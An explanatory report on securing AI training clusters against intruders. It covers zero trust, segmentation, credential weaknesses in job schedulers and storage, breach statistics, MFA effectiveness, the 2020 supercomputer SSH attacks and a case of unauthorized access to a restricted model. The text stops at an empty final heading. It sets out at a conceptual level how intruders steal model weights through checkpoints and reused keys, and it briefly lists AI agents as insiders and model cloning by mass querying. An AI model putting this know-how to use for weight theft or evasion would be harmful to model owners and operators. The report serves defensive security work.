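# Securing large AI training clusters: continuous authentication, segmentation and the containment of intruders

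## How an AI training cluster is built and what zero trust asks of it

A large AI training cluster consists of thousands of servers that work together on one calculation. Each server, or node, holds several accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that carry out the arithmetic of machine learning. A fast internal network connects the nodes so that software can use them almost as a single machine. The calculation takes weeks or months and produces the model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

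Engineers build the internal network for speed, and checks slow it down. A program that is already inside can therefore often open connections to many other machines. An intruder who obtains one valid credential can often do the same. A credential is anything that proves identity to a system, such as a password, cryptographic key, certificate, session cookie or access token. Lateral movement is an intruder's movement from the first compromised machine or account to others inside the organisation. Reach is the systems and data an intruder can get to from a given machine or credential. Operators can reduce reach through segmentation, which divides a network or cluster so that machines can communicate only where a rule allows it. They can also check identity more often and more narrowly, so that a stolen credential gives access to less.

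There is little written guidance on securing such clusters. *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026) states that the field lacks established standards and best practices. It is the first public draft of Special Publication 800-239 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), and it covers only the computing environment. The building, power and cooling, supply chain and staff belong to a separate effort. NIST took comments until 25 September 2026, and no revised version seems to have appeared by early October. A revision may have a different title, because a recent executive order directs agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

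### The four zones

Guo and Tomlinson divide an AI data centre into computing, data storage, access and management zones. They take the division from Special Publication 800-223 of February 2024, in which NIST described high-performance computing systems, or scientific supercomputers.

The computing zone holds the nodes. Within a rack, links such as Nvidia's NVLink join the accelerators directly, and between racks a network such as InfiniBand carries the data. Nearly all of this is east-west traffic, which runs between machines inside a data centre. While a model trains, its weights are held in the accelerators' memory alongside the training data and the gradients (the corrections that each training step produces). An intruder here could copy weights out of memory or tamper with the run so that the model comes out subtly wrong. An intruder could also use the accelerators, which are expensive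 to rent, for other work.

The data storage zone holds datasets on local disks, on file systems and above all in object storage, which keeps each item as a labelled unit and offers two basic operations, PUT and GET. It also holds checkpoints, which are snapshots of a partly trained model that let a run resume after a crash. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), a think-tank study of clusters for frontier models, points out that a checkpoint is also a portable copy of the model. This is probably the best of the four zones for a thief, because the weights are already in files made for reloading and don't have to be pieced together from the memory of hundreds of accelerators.

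Only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. It contains login nodes, where users get a command line, along with web portals and the data transfer nodes that move large files in and out. In an AI data centre it also contains a gateway that receives queries for finished models and routes them to the right servers. An intruder here wants other people's credentials and sessions. NIST lists password guessing and session hijacking among the threats, and says that users who share a login node can see one another's commands and jobs. The zone is also the natural route for moving stolen data out.

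Administrators run the cluster from the management zone, which holds the job scheduler, the identity records, the configuration database and the logs. The separate network to the baseboard management controllers also starts there. These controllers are small processors on each server's motherboard that let an administrator restart the machine, replace its firmware or change how it boots, even if its operating system has crashed. Ordinary users never need to log in to this zone, so NIST describes extra barriers in front of it, such as a guarded relay machine or a private network connection with its own login. An intruder who gets through gains control of every node and of the logs that would record the intrusion. The Foundation for American Innovation says the management plane (the systems that configure, schedule, monitor and power the machines) multiplies the damage from an intrusion, and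 recommends that operators put it in their most protected tier.

### One training job and its credentials

When a researcher starts a training run, the details vary by site, but the arrangement below is common on clusters that use Slurm, a supercomputing scheduler that many AI clusters have adopted.

She connects from her laptop to a login node with SSH, the standard program for opening a remote command line. Her credential is an SSH key, a secret file on the laptop, and at better-defended sites she also types a one-time code. The key is a standing credential, which means it stays valid until someone revokes it. NIST regards login with more than one factor as a proven way to reduce unauthorised access, but the second factor protects only this step.

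Next she submits the job. The login node sends the scheduler a request for, say, 64 nodes, with a short-lived token that contains her user number. On many Slurm clusters a program called MUNGE makes the token, and the scheduler can verify it because every machine in the cluster holds the same secret key. This is convenient but rather fragile, because anyone with administrator rights on a single node can read the key and make tokens in another user's name. AI data centres increasingly use Kubernetes, a system for managing software containers. There, the researcher presents a token or certificate to the control server, and Kubernetes by default places another token inside each job's container.

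The scheduler then starts her program on the 64 nodes under her user number. She does not prove her identity again; the scheduler acts on her behalf, with high privileges. Once the program runs, the nodes exchange gradients by remote direct memory access (RDMA), in which one machine reads or writes another's memory without involving its operating system. No user credential accompanies those reads and writes. NIST warns that they may also bypass protections that the core of the operating system would apply.

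The credential a job needs to read its training data depends on the kind of storage. According to NIST, most supercomputer file systems rely on the operating system of the node that mounts them to enforce permissions, so the effective credential is whatever user ID the node sends. A rogue machine that mounts such a file system has complete control of all the data in it. Object storage is stricter and usually requires an access key or token with each request. But the key is often stored in a configuration file or setting that the job can read, so an intruder inside the job can read it too.

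The job periodically saves the model in a checkpoint, using the same user number or access key. It must also be able to read checkpoints to resume after a crash, so the credential used to save the model can also be used to retrieve it.

The sequence contains only one strong check, at login. After that, each machine relies on the information about the user passed along by the previous one. NIST notes that, depending on the configuration, this can make "root" (the administrator account with full control) on one compute node equivalent to root on every system in the cluster.

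### How an AI data centre differs from a supercomputer

Scientific supercomputers share nearly all of this. Several of the differences that Guo and Tomlinson list, such as the lower numerical precision of AI arithmetic or the stacked memory beside the accelerators, hardly affect an intruder's reach. Differences in the access zone matter more. An AI data centre may serve finished models from the same facility, in which case its gateway takes in queries from outside, while its storage pulls in external datasets and sends models and data out. Containers and virtual machines add a layer of software that an attacker can try to break out of. The largest AI data centres are also now much larger than the fastest conventional supercomputers, and their hardware fails daily or even hourly, which makes an intruder's activity harder to pick out.

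Not every site has all of these problems. The Foundation for American Innovation confines its analysis to a cluster with one owner and one tenant that is used only to train frontier models. (A tenant is a customer, team or project that shares a cluster with others and should be isolated from them.) Such a cluster has no public gateway and no other tenants' workloads on neighbouring nodes, but its fast network, checkpoints and management plane still need protection.

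Guo and Tomlinson sort the threats under fourteen headings. Six bear directly on how far an intruder can get:

- Virtual environments: an attacker escapes from a container or virtual machine to the host underneath, or to a neighbour's memory.
- Multiple tenants: data leaks between customers who share hardware, and the operator, the model's owner and the user each have reasons to distrust the other two.
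- Insiders: employees, contractors and administrators can abuse their access. The draft counts AI agents among the insiders, because they act with some autonomy from within.
- Firmware: malicious code in a management controller or in the software that boots a server runs below the operating system and survives a reinstallation.
- Accelerators: if nobody clears a GPU's memory between jobs, the next tenant may read what the last one left.
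- Training across several data centres: the long-distance links give attackers traffic to intercept.

The remaining eight are supply-chain attacks, malicious prompts (including mass querying to clone a model), denial of service, the growing attack surface (including AI-assisted attackers), data quality and provenance, scale, regulation and logging, and silent data corruption. Silent data corruption is a hardware fault in which a chip returns a wrong result without reporting an error, and it can happen without an attacker. The list mixes attacks with engineering problems. Guo and Tomlinson call firmware threats among the most significant, but they do not otherwise rank the entries or estimate how often each occurs. Stolen credentials have no separate heading, which is odd given how much of the job described above depends on them.

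### Perimeter security and zero trust

Perimeter security, the traditional defence, puts firewalls and a login at the boundary of the organisation's network and leaves the inside largely open. *Zero Trust Architecture* (NIST Special Publication 800-207, 2020) describes a weakness of this approach that applies directly to the training job: an authenticated user gets access to a broad collection of resources, and once attackers are through the boundary, nothing hinders their lateral movement. Perimeter firewalls block attacks from the internet but are much less useful against somebody who is already inside.

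Zero trust is a security design in which being on the internal network grants no access, and each request is judged on identity, device and context. The idea is older than the name. A group called the Jericho Forum campaigned in 2004 against trust based on network location, and John Kindervag, then an analyst at the research firm Forrester, later coined the term. In its formal definition NIST speaks of "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that its owner views as already compromised. Least privilege means that a user or program gets only the permissions its task requires. Seven tenets fill in the definition. Paraphrased:

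1. Every data source and computing service is a resource that needs protection. On a cluster that includes the checkpoint store, the scheduler and the management controllers.
2. All communication gets the same protection wherever it comes from. A request from inside the building must meet the same requirements as one from outside.
3. Access covers one resource for one session, with the fewest privileges that will do the job. Permission for one resource does not carry over to another.
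4. Policy is dynamic. It can take account of the user's identity, the software on the requesting machine, the time, the location and past behaviour.
5. The organisation monitors the security of every machine it owns, and may refuse connections from one with known vulnerabilities.
6. Authentication and authorisation come before access and recur during it, for example after a set time or when behaviour looks unusual. This is continuous authentication.
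7. The organisation collects what it can about its machines, its traffic and its access requests, and uses that to improve its policies.

NIST calls these an ideal, and accepts that an organisation may not manage all of them in pure form.

Zero trust access control has two main parts. A policy decision point decides whether to allow each request, and a policy enforcement point, which sits between the requester and the resource, applies the decision. When a job requests a checkpoint, for example, the enforcement point in front of the storage holds the request and passes it to the decision point. There, the policy engine checks the request against the access rules and other evidence, such as the requesting node's patch level, recent activity logs and reports of current attacks, then grants or denies access. If access is granted, a second component, the policy administrator, issues any token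 the session needs and tells the enforcement point to open the connection. If the engine withdraws access during the session, the administrator has the connection closed. These messages travel on a control network separate from the one that carries the data.

NIST calls the area behind each enforcement point an implicit trust zone and illustrates it with airport security. Passengers pass through one checkpoint, and everyone in the departure area is then treated as equally screened. Because the checkpoint cannot control what happens beyond it, the zone should be as small as possible. In practice, that means moving checks from the edge of the network towards each resource.

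In a training cluster, zero trust is difficult to enforce on the network between accelerators. The storage, the scheduler and the login nodes can all have an enforcement point in front of them, but this network generally cannot have an ordinary one. The Foundation for American Innovation reports that the usual points of inspection and enforcement do not exist there, and that the volume of east-west traffic makes conventional segmentation less useful. No policy engine is going to check every memory read in an RDMA exchange. However, NIST asks for a decision per session and allows that the check may have happened "sometime recently", so an operator can reasonably treat a job as a session and check identity when the job starts. The drawback is that all of the job's nodes then form one implicit trust zone for as long as it runs, which for a large model may be months.

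### What the draft recommends on access and isolation

Guo and Tomlinson endorse zero trust for AI data centres, with "strict and continuous authentication and authorization" of every user, device, application and workflow. They want operators to closely monitor the AI gateway, which they treat as a chokepoint, and to log users' queries and the models' responses. They also want operators to watch for unusual communication between processes inside the cluster, because lateral movement would show up there. They say a person should give final approval for critical actions, though their example is a team accidentally releasing the wrong model rather than model theft.

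Two hardware measures complement zero trust. A hardware root of trust is a tamper-resistant component that verifies software before it runs, which counters attacks on firmware. Confidential computing processes data inside a protected part of the chip, where even the data centre's operators cannot read it. Confidential computing is more relevant to limiting an intruder's reach, because it could in principle protect the model weights even after the intruder has taken over the operating system.

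Guo and Tomlinson write in their draft that a zero trust approach prevents an attacker from stealing the model even if one component is compromised. This overstates the protection, which depends on the component. If an attacker compromises a compute node in the middle of a training run, the job on that node is already authorized to read the checkpoints, so even a perfectly enforced policy will allow the request. They offer no measurement or case to support the claim.

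They say surprisingly little about isolation. They mention limits on how fast data can pass through the gateways of high-security sites and, in some cases, a physical gap between a cluster and other networks, but they don't specify how to divide the accelerator network. NIST's older supercomputer guide is more concrete. It "highly recommended" several separate physical networks: one for management, one for high-speed computation and others for purposes such as user logins, each connected only to the machines that need it. This keeps ordinary users' traffic away from the management controllers, but it does not separate compute nodes from one another. Mechanisms inside the network have to do that.

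Special Publication 800-234 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026) provides detailed controls for operators, adapting 60 entries from NIST's general catalogue of security controls to high-performance computing. The final version came out on 4 May 2026, according to NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Working Group*. It is the closest fit for AI training clusters, but it builds on the catalogue's moderate baseline, one level below the high-impact baseline that the Foundation for American Innovation recommends as the starting point for frontier training.

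None of this binds private companies at present, but the law firm Wiley Rein tells clients in *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026) that the final version of the draft may become part of federal procurement terms, as earlier NIST publications did. The firm also notes that the draft describes responsibility as shared among operators, tenants and model owners but assigns most of it to operators.

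### Reach in a cluster of 1,000 nodes

An operator has to design segmentation and identity together. In a cluster of 1,000 nodes on a flat network, where any node can open a connection to any other, an intruder on one compromised node can try the 999 others. Some attempts will fail, but nothing in the network prevents the intruder from trying.

If the operator divides a 1,000-node cluster into 20 isolated segments of 50 nodes, an intruder on one node can try to attack the other 49 in that segment but can't reach the 950 outside it. Segmentation cuts the intruder's reach by a factor of about 20, even if the operator fixes no vulnerabilities.

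Suppose the compromised node holds an administrator credential valid in every segment, perhaps a key that a maintenance script left behind. Administrators need a path into all 20 segments, usually through the management network, and the credential lets the intruder use it, so reach returns to 999 nodes. In one respect this is worse than the flat network, because the intruder can now log in to the other nodes instead of only looking for weaknesses in them. If each segment has *s* nodes and the credential works in *k* segments, including the one where the intruder starts, reach is *ks* − 1. With 50-node segments, reach is 49 nodes if the credential works only in the starting segment, and each further segment that accepts it adds 50, regardless of the firewall rules between segments.

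Good credentials on a flat network fail in a different way. Even if administrators have a separate credential for each segment-sized group of nodes, the intruder can still probe 999 machines for an unpatched service that requires no credential. NIST acknowledges that in designs that rest on identity alone, anyone with basic connectivity can map the network or flood it with traffic. In the same publication, NIST says that microsegmentation, which is segmentation applied to single machines or workloads, needs a programme for governing identities to function fully.

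A training job that runs on 400 nodes needs all of them to exchange gradients, so they have to share a segment, and an intruder on any one of them can reach at least 399 others. The largest runs therefore need the largest segments, and their weights are presumably the most worth stealing. Counting nodes also understates the damage when storage is shared. In a 1,000-node cluster, if the 50 nodes of one segment can read the store that holds every project's checkpoints, an intruder in that segment can copy them all without reaching the other 950 nodes.

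Removing an intruder also depends on revoking stolen credentials. Defenders can disconnect the first compromised node within minutes, but a copied administrator key keeps working from anywhere with a path to the cluster until someone revokes it. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* describes a similar problem with AI agents, raised at a NIST workshop in May 2026. Participants said that isolating a single host may not contain a compromised agent with access to other tools and services, and they thought credential revocation was one of the areas that needed more work.

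## How often attackers get in with stolen credentials

An operator with a limited budget has to balance identity checks against faster patching, and the right balance depends partly on how intruders usually get in. In the 2026 editions of two widely cited annual counts, far more intrusions began with a software vulnerability than with a stolen credential. But attackers who got in some other way often used stolen credentials later, and this later use matters more for how far an intruder can get inside a cluster.

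### The 2026 figures

The larger count is the Data Breach Investigations Report (DBIR) by Verizon, an American telecoms company. Verizon compiles it from cases sent in by almost a hundred organisations, including forensics firms, police forces and insurance brokers. The *2026 DBIR Executive Summary* (2026) covers more than 22,000 breaches in 145 countries, from cases dated November 2024 to October 2025. A breach here is an incident in which data is confirmed to have reached an unauthorised party.

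Verizon's *2026 DBIR* (2026) covers how attackers first got in for about 20,000 breaches, excluding those that began with a mistake or an insider's misuse of access. In 31% of these, attackers got in by exploiting a vulnerability, up from 20% a year earlier. Credential abuse fell from 22% to 13%, and Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026) notes that it lost first place for the first time in the report's 19-year history. Part of the fall is because Verizon began to separately count pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to win someone's trust, often over the phone. Under the old method, credential abuse would have been 16%.

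Attackers first got in with stolen credentials in 9% of the intrusions counted in Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026), down from 16% in 2024. Mandiant is the Google business that organisations hire to investigate intrusions. The report draws on more than 500,000 hours of its own investigations during 2025, and the percentages cover only the cases in which investigators could identify how the attacker first got in.

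| How the attacker first got in | Verizon | Mandiant |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited vulnerability | 31% | 32% |
| Stolen credentials | 13% | 9% |
| Phishing (Mandiant: by email only) | 16% | 6% |
| Pretexting (Mandiant: voice phishing) | 6% | 11% |
| Access that another attacker had already gained | no separate figure | 10% |

Stolen credentials overtake exploited vulnerabilities if the count includes every stage of a breach. Verizon found credential abuse somewhere in 39% of cases. Its separate tally of techniques puts stolen credentials at 36% and exploited vulnerabilities at 32%. The wider count hardly raises the share for exploits but roughly triples the share for credentials. Out of 100 breaches, about 13 began with a stolen credential and another 26 or so involved one later. Some of those 26 are presumably phishing cases in which the attacker used the password obtained by phishing. In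 the others, the credential probably helped the intruder move from one system to the next.

The Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) reports that in 83% of the DBIR's cases of privilege escalation, where an intruder gains more rights than he started with, nobody exploited a vulnerability. The Center, which contributes data to the DBIR, attributes this to misconfiguration and excessive permissions as well as stolen credentials, all problems that patching would have done little to prevent.

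### Why the shares differ

The two samples are quite different. Mandiant's cases come from organisations that hired it after a targeted attack, and high technology is the largest group, at 17%. Verizon covers many more kinds of victim, and for the 2026 edition it collected more data in bulk from large extortion and espionage campaigns. A gang that exploits one flaw at hundreds of companies adds hundreds of breaches to the data, so this change in collection may explain some of the jump in exploits. The mix of industries also matters, since in Verizon's data credential abuse began 8% of breaches in education and 15% in finance.

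The categories also overlap, because phishing is often used to steal credentials. Verizon's shares for credential abuse, phishing and pretexting add up to 35%, ahead of exploits. The same sum for Mandiant is 26%, still behind exploits. Both sums overstate credential theft, since some phishing installs malware and doesn't involve a password, but they show how much the ranking depends on how the analyst defines the categories.

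Other security companies use broader categories. Sophos (2026) groups brute-force guessing, phishing and other credential attacks as "identity-related" causes, and reports that these are the dominant means of first access in the cases it handles. Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026) says that identity weaknesses "played a material role" in almost 90% of investigations. That is a much looser test than Verizon's, since an account with too many permissions could meet it even if nobody stole a credential. Both companies sell security products, and neither finding is directly comparable with the 9% or the 13%.

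Unknown causes add further uncertainty. Suppose investigators could not identify the way in for 30% of cases (an invented figure). A 9% share of the remaining 70% is about 6% of all cases. If every unknown case had also begun with a stolen credential, the true share would be 36%. It is unlikely to be that high, but stolen credentials are probably undercounted, because an exploit tends to leave crashes or odd files behind, while a login with a valid password looks like any other login. Verizon has a similar problem because it records the first action it can determine, which may not be the first thing the attacker did.

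### How attackers steal credentials

In ordinary phishing, an email leads the victim to a copy of a login page, and the attacker collects whatever the victim types. Email phishing has declined steadily in Mandiant's cases, from 22% in 2022 to 6% in 2025, while attackers have turned to the telephone. One group, which Mandiant calls UNC3944, phoned help desks, posed as employees and asked staff to reset passwords and change the settings for the second login factor. If the help desk agrees, the attacker can log in despite the second factor.

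Infostealers are malicious programs that collect saved passwords and session cookies from an infected computer and send them to a criminal, who often sells them. ASIS International's *Verizon DBIR Compromised* covers a 2024 presentation of Verizon's findings, in which the speaker described marketplaces for these credentials and cookies. Initial access brokers then sell working logins to ransomware gangs. Help Net Security reports that among ransomware victims with an earlier credential leak, half had the leak in the 95 days before the attack. This is consistent with leaks leading to attacks but doesn't prove it, because large organisations leak credentials often, so many would have had a recent leak anyway.

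Programmers also leave credentials in source code, and Mandiant lists exposed code repositories and databases among the sources of stolen credentials. Its record of 2025 campaigns includes a group that exploited a software flaw and used TruffleHog, which searches files for secrets, and XMRig, which mines cryptocurrency. This approach would work well against a compute cluster, because a single compromised job could give the attacker processors for mining and access keys to use elsewhere.

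Some attackers steal session tokens. After a user enters a password and a second factor, the server sends the browser a session token, a long random value usually stored in a cookie. The browser attaches it to every later request so that the user does not have to log in each time. Most session tokens work for whoever holds them, so an attacker can copy one and send it from his own machine, and the server will treat the request as part of a session that has already passed both checks. The stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it, unless the server also checks something the attacker can't copy, such as a key locked inside the user's device.

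SpyCloud's *Top Takeaways from the 2026 Verizon Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) gives two examples of token theft from 2025. CitrixBleed 2 was a flaw in Citrix's remote-access equipment that let attackers read session tokens from its memory. An analyst could reasonably classify such a case as an exploit, although the attacker stole a credential. In device code phishing, the attacker starts a login on their own machine, receives a short code, and persuades the victim to enter it on the genuine site. The victim completes the second factor, and the attacker's machine receives the token. SpyCloud sells protection against this sort of theft, but how these attacks work is not disputed.

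### Snowflake and Salesloft Drift

Two large cases show the difference between stealing a login and stealing a token. Snowflake is a cloud company that stores and analyses other companies' data. In 2024 attackers obtained its customers' login details and used them to take the data those customers kept there. To Snowflake, each theft would have looked at first like a customer logging in. Verizon uses the campaign as its example of thieves using a customer's own account to attack the supplier's systems.

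A second factor would have made the stolen passwords much less useful, and many customers seem to have realised this. In a later snapshot, 14% of organisations had a Snowflake administrator account with the second factor switched off, while 37% had such an account on rented cloud infrastructure. Verizon thinks the campaign explains the difference. The 37% is more worrying for AI developers because many of them train on rented infrastructure, where an administrator account may control the machines as well as the data.

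The second case, in August 2025, involved OAuth tokens rather than passwords. An OAuth token lets one program act on another service without a person logging in. Many businesses had granted these tokens to Drift, a sales tool from Salesloft, to connect it to their customer records at Salesforce. Attackers compromised the tokens, or the keys for producing them, and used the tokens to get customer data from Salesforce. Because Drift served many businesses, one compromise gave the attackers access to many sets of records.

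A second factor at login could not have stopped this, because programs presented the tokens and nobody was there to type a code. Useful protections limit how long a token lasts, which data it opens and which machines it works from. A training job's storage key is the same kind of credential. The job has to read its data unattended, so the key must work without a person's approval, and a thief who steals it can use it the same way.

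The Drift thefts probably add little to the headline share for stolen credentials, because Mandiant counts compromises that start at a third party separately. It says this category, 5% of its cases, includes several attacks on online software platforms. In Verizon's data, third parties were involved in 48% of breaches, up from 30% a year earlier, though that figure also counts flaws in a supplier's software. Only 23% of the third-party organisations in one of Verizon's datasets had fully fixed missing or badly configured second factors on their cloud accounts.

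### Outsiders reach Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release because of its hacking abilities, and offered it to a limited number of companies for testing. A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access that day and kept using the model, according to a Bloomberg story relayed in Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who said the group had not used the model for cybersecurity purposes.

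SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the group got in with the credentials of a member who worked for a third-party contractor. The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* adds that the group found the model by guessing its web address. If both accounts are right, the contractor's login opened the supplier's environment, and nothing further checked whether that account was entitled to use the model. NIST describes this weakness in perimeter security. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no indication that the activity had gone beyond the supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems.

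The group gained use of a model, which is a much smaller loss than a copy of its weights. The credential may not have been stolen, since its owner apparently belonged to the group, and a second factor does little against a person who is willing to share it. Verizon leaves the misuse of legitimate access out of its first-access figures, so a case like this might not appear in the 13%. Mandiant attributes 6% of its cases to insiders, mostly North Korean IT workers, but it also found criminals bribing employees and contractors for their credentials.

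### How much a second factor helps

The most detailed field evidence on multifactor authentication (MFA), or login with more than one factor, comes from *How effective is multifactor authentication at deterring cyberattacks?* (2023). Meyer, Burt and colleagues, who all worked at Microsoft, studied business accounts on Azure Active Directory, the company's login service, between April and September 2022.

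Microsoft's researchers could not review every account, so they adapted a method that epidemiologists use for under-reported conditions. Specialists reviewed the logs of a set of accounts with suspicious activity and counted the confirmed compromises. The researchers then used a random sample of all accounts to estimate what proportion of the whole this reviewed set represented, and divided the count by that proportion to estimate the total number of compromises. For accounts with MFA, the specialists found 1,525 compromises and the proportion was about 2.6%, which gives a total of roughly 59,000. For accounts without MFA, they found 15,195 and the proportion was about 0.2%, which gives roughly 7.1 million.

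Of all accounts with MFA, 0.0079% were compromised, compared with 1.0071% of all accounts without it. The reduction in risk is 99.22% (1 − 0.0079/1.0071).

Much of that figure comes from the scaling. The specialists found about ten times as many compromised accounts without MFA as with it, and adjusting for the estimated proportions raises that ratio to about 119. If the random sample was unrepresentative, the 99.22% is inaccurate, though even a tenfold difference would be large. The groups were also self-selected. An organisation that requires MFA is probably more careful in other ways, and an attacker with a long list of passwords will target the accounts that lack it.

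The separate test on leaked passwords is smaller but easier to interpret, and it is closer to the situation of an operator after an infostealer has infected a researcher's laptop. Meyer and colleagues took 128,000 accounts whose passwords had leaked and found 7,861 that had MFA and on which attackers had demonstrably tried the password. MFA stopped 98.56% of these attempts. Codes sent by text message failed 1.66% of the time, compared with just under 1% for codes or notifications in Microsoft's own app. The test has no figure for phishing-resistant authentication, which uses a cryptographic key bound to the genuine site so that a fake site can't capture anything reusable. Google gives its staff hardware security keys that work this way.

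A failure rate of 1.44% is excellent for one account, but the risk grows with the number of accounts an attacker can try. If an attacker holds the leaked passwords of 50 employees and each attempt succeeds or fails independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9856⁵⁰, or about 52%. The potential damage depends on what the compromised account can reach.

Determined attackers get past MFA more often than average ones. Meyer and colleagues cite a 2019 Google study of consumer accounts in which login challenges and MFA stopped all automated attacks, 96% of bulk phishing and 76% of targeted attacks. They warn that these percentages are not directly comparable with their own. Still, anyone trying to steal a frontier model's weights would be running a targeted attack, so 76% is probably a better guide than 99% to how often MFA would stop them. Even 76% may be too high, because help-desk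 impersonation and token theft bypass the second factor altogether.

### From company breaches to training clusters

These percentages don't measure the probability that someone will break into a training cluster, because Verizon and Mandiant count only intrusions that happened, not failed attempts or organisations that nobody attacked. The share for stolen credentials could also fall while the number of thefts rose, if exploits rose faster. Mandiant doesn't list AI developers as a separate industry, so they presumably fall under high technology, and it counts a breach of a company's email the same way as a breach of its accelerators.

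Most attackers in the data want money. Ransomware featured in 48% of the breaches Verizon studied, and state-affiliated groups in only about 15%. A ransomware gang can move on to another victim when an account has MFA, but a group that wants one particular model has no such alternative and can keep trying for months.

The Microsoft study covers people logging in to a commercial identity service. On a cluster, the equivalent is a researcher logging in at the access node, where a second factor should help about as much as it does elsewhere. The study does not cover SSH keys that work without a second factor, or the credentials a job uses after login. The evidence on how those fail comes from individual intrusions, such as the 2020 attacks on supercomputers and the one at Hugging Face in July 2026.

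## Attacks on shared compute: stolen SSH keys and open job schedulers

In May 2020, research computing centres across Europe cut off access to their supercomputers within days of one another because intruders were using stolen SSH logins to move from centre to centre. From 2023, other attackers took over AI clusters whose interface for submitting jobs required no login.

### Which centres closed in May 2020

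The University of Edinburgh closed ARCHER, then the UK's main academic supercomputer, on 11 May, after an attack on its login nodes. ARCHER's operators soon told users that the problem affected computers "in the UK and elsewhere in Europe", according to Security Boulevard's *Cyberattack Against UK Supercomputer ARCHER Forces Operators to Disable Access for Scientists* (2020). The system was still down a week later, when Infosecurity Magazine covered the attacks.

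German centres stayed closed for longer. The Leibniz Supercomputing Centre (LRZ) near Munich had cut outside access to all its systems by 14 May, according to LMU's *NOTE* (2020). Its largest machine kept computing, but researchers could not collect their results online. On 4 June, LRZ (2020) was still preparing to let them back in, but only from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m. Five systems in Baden-Württemberg went out of service, according to bwHPC's *IT security incident*. Two belonged to the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, and KIT (2020) reports that they came back in mid-June, after about a month. The Jülich centre shut three more, and Silicon UK's *Supercomputers Across Europe Shut Down After Crypto-Mining Attacks* reports further incidents in Dresden, Barcelona and Switzerland.

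The number of closures overstates the number of break-ins. Isambard, a regional British machine, went offline although its staff found no evidence of a break-in, according to HPC-UK's *HPC RSE Meeting Notes* (2020). A centre in Göttingen checked its systems, found no traces of an intrusion and stayed open, according to GWDG's notice to users, *Information*.

The most detailed public timeline is in *An Attack on the Nation's Supercomputers*, by the University of Bath's incident commander, Davenport (2026). On 12 May his colleagues found an account with onward access to Balena, the university's cluster of about 400 users. That evening he authorised a temporary block on outgoing access. By the next afternoon the staff believed that intruders had compromised Balena, and they took it offline until 22 May. Warnings had spread poorly. News of the attacks passed from Jülich to the German office of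 Cray, ARCHER's supplier, then to Cray's British office, and from there to ARCHER's operators.

### How one stolen key opened several centres

The security team of EGI, a federation of European research computing centres, issued an advisory on the attacks that described an attacker "hopping from one victim to another using compromised SSH credentials" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine). The attacker logged in from three networks it had already compromised, one of them at a university in Kraków. On 20 May, EGI (2020) added that it had no evidence of intrusions at its federation's data centres.

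An SSH key is a pair of linked numbers. The user copies the public half to each machine she wants to log in to and keeps the private half in a file on her own computer. When she connects, her computer uses the private half to sign a value unique to that connection, and the server checks the signature against the public half. The private half never crosses the network, so an eavesdropper learns nothing reusable, but this does not protect the key from someone who can read the file. Davenport concludes that SSH suited a time when attackers were outside, even if they were listening to the traffic, and that it does not suit the present.

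A server also accepts an ordinary SSH key until someone deletes the public half from the user's account, which may never happen after a researcher changes jobs. Short-lived SSH certificates, which the British supercomputer Isambard-AI uses, remove this problem. The user can encrypt the private half of a key with a passphrase, but SSH doesn't require one. The administrator of the receiving machine sees only the public half and can't tell whether the private half has a passphrase or which computers hold copies of it.

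Clusters usually keep home directories on shared storage, so a user's files appear on every node. A researcher who often copies data between two centres may store a private key in her home directory at the first to log in to the second. An intruder who gains administrator rights at the first centre can read that key, along with everyone else's. Davenport calls two other SSH files "the answer to a villain's prayer": the list of machines each user has connected to, and the settings file that many users keep with the user names and keys for those machines.

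Users therefore connect otherwise separate centres. Davenport explains that researchers in Britain start on a university cluster and work up to regional and national machines, and that the heaviest users collect accounts wherever they can. Suppose 20 people have accounts at the same two centres, and each has a 10% chance of having left a usable key to the second centre at the first (invented figures). If their habits are independent, an intruder at the first centre has a 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%, chance of finding at least one key. A break-in at the first centre can therefore expose the second, even if the second is well run.

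A stolen key gives an intruder only one user's rights, but at least one British centre's intruder then gained root access. An alert that reached Bath on 13 May described two hidden files, one that opened a root command line and another that probably altered the logs. In *World-wide attack on HPC infrastructure* (2020), RPTU asked administrators in Kaiserslautern, Germany, to look for a file with the same name as the first, so the same toolkit was probably in use in both countries. Davenport thinks the intruders used a flaw that defenders did not yet know about, and he wrote in June 2026 that it was still not publicly known. Bath had to bring Balena back without being sure that its updates had fixed the flaw.

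The damage could also have spread beyond computing centres. Balena accepted the same password as Bath's email, laptops and examination system, which served 25,000 people. An intruder with root could have recorded passwords as people typed them, so Bath made everyone who had been active on Balena between 3 and 15 May change their university password. It found no evidence of a password recorder.

### What the intruders wanted

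EGI's team said the purpose was to mine Monero, a cryptocurrency. It found that some compromised machines did the mining while others relayed traffic for the attackers, according to Vumetric's *Crypto-Mining Campaign Hits European Supercomputers* (2020). But a University of Edinburgh spokesman said reports that the ARCHER incident was about mining "are incorrect", in a statement carried by The Block's *Academic super-computers targeted by malicious crypto miners* (2020). The university had found no sign that the intruders had affected research or personal data.

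Davenport suspects that the mining was camouflage. LRZ's director, Dieter Kranzlmüller, dismissed both the mining explanation and the rumour that the intruders wanted coronavirus research as "mere theories", and prosecutors were still investigating. EGI's advisory described two incidents as only potentially related, so more than one group, with different aims, may have been involved. There is documented evidence of mining on some machines but none of research theft, though an intruder who could alter the logs might have hidden it.

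### What the centres changed

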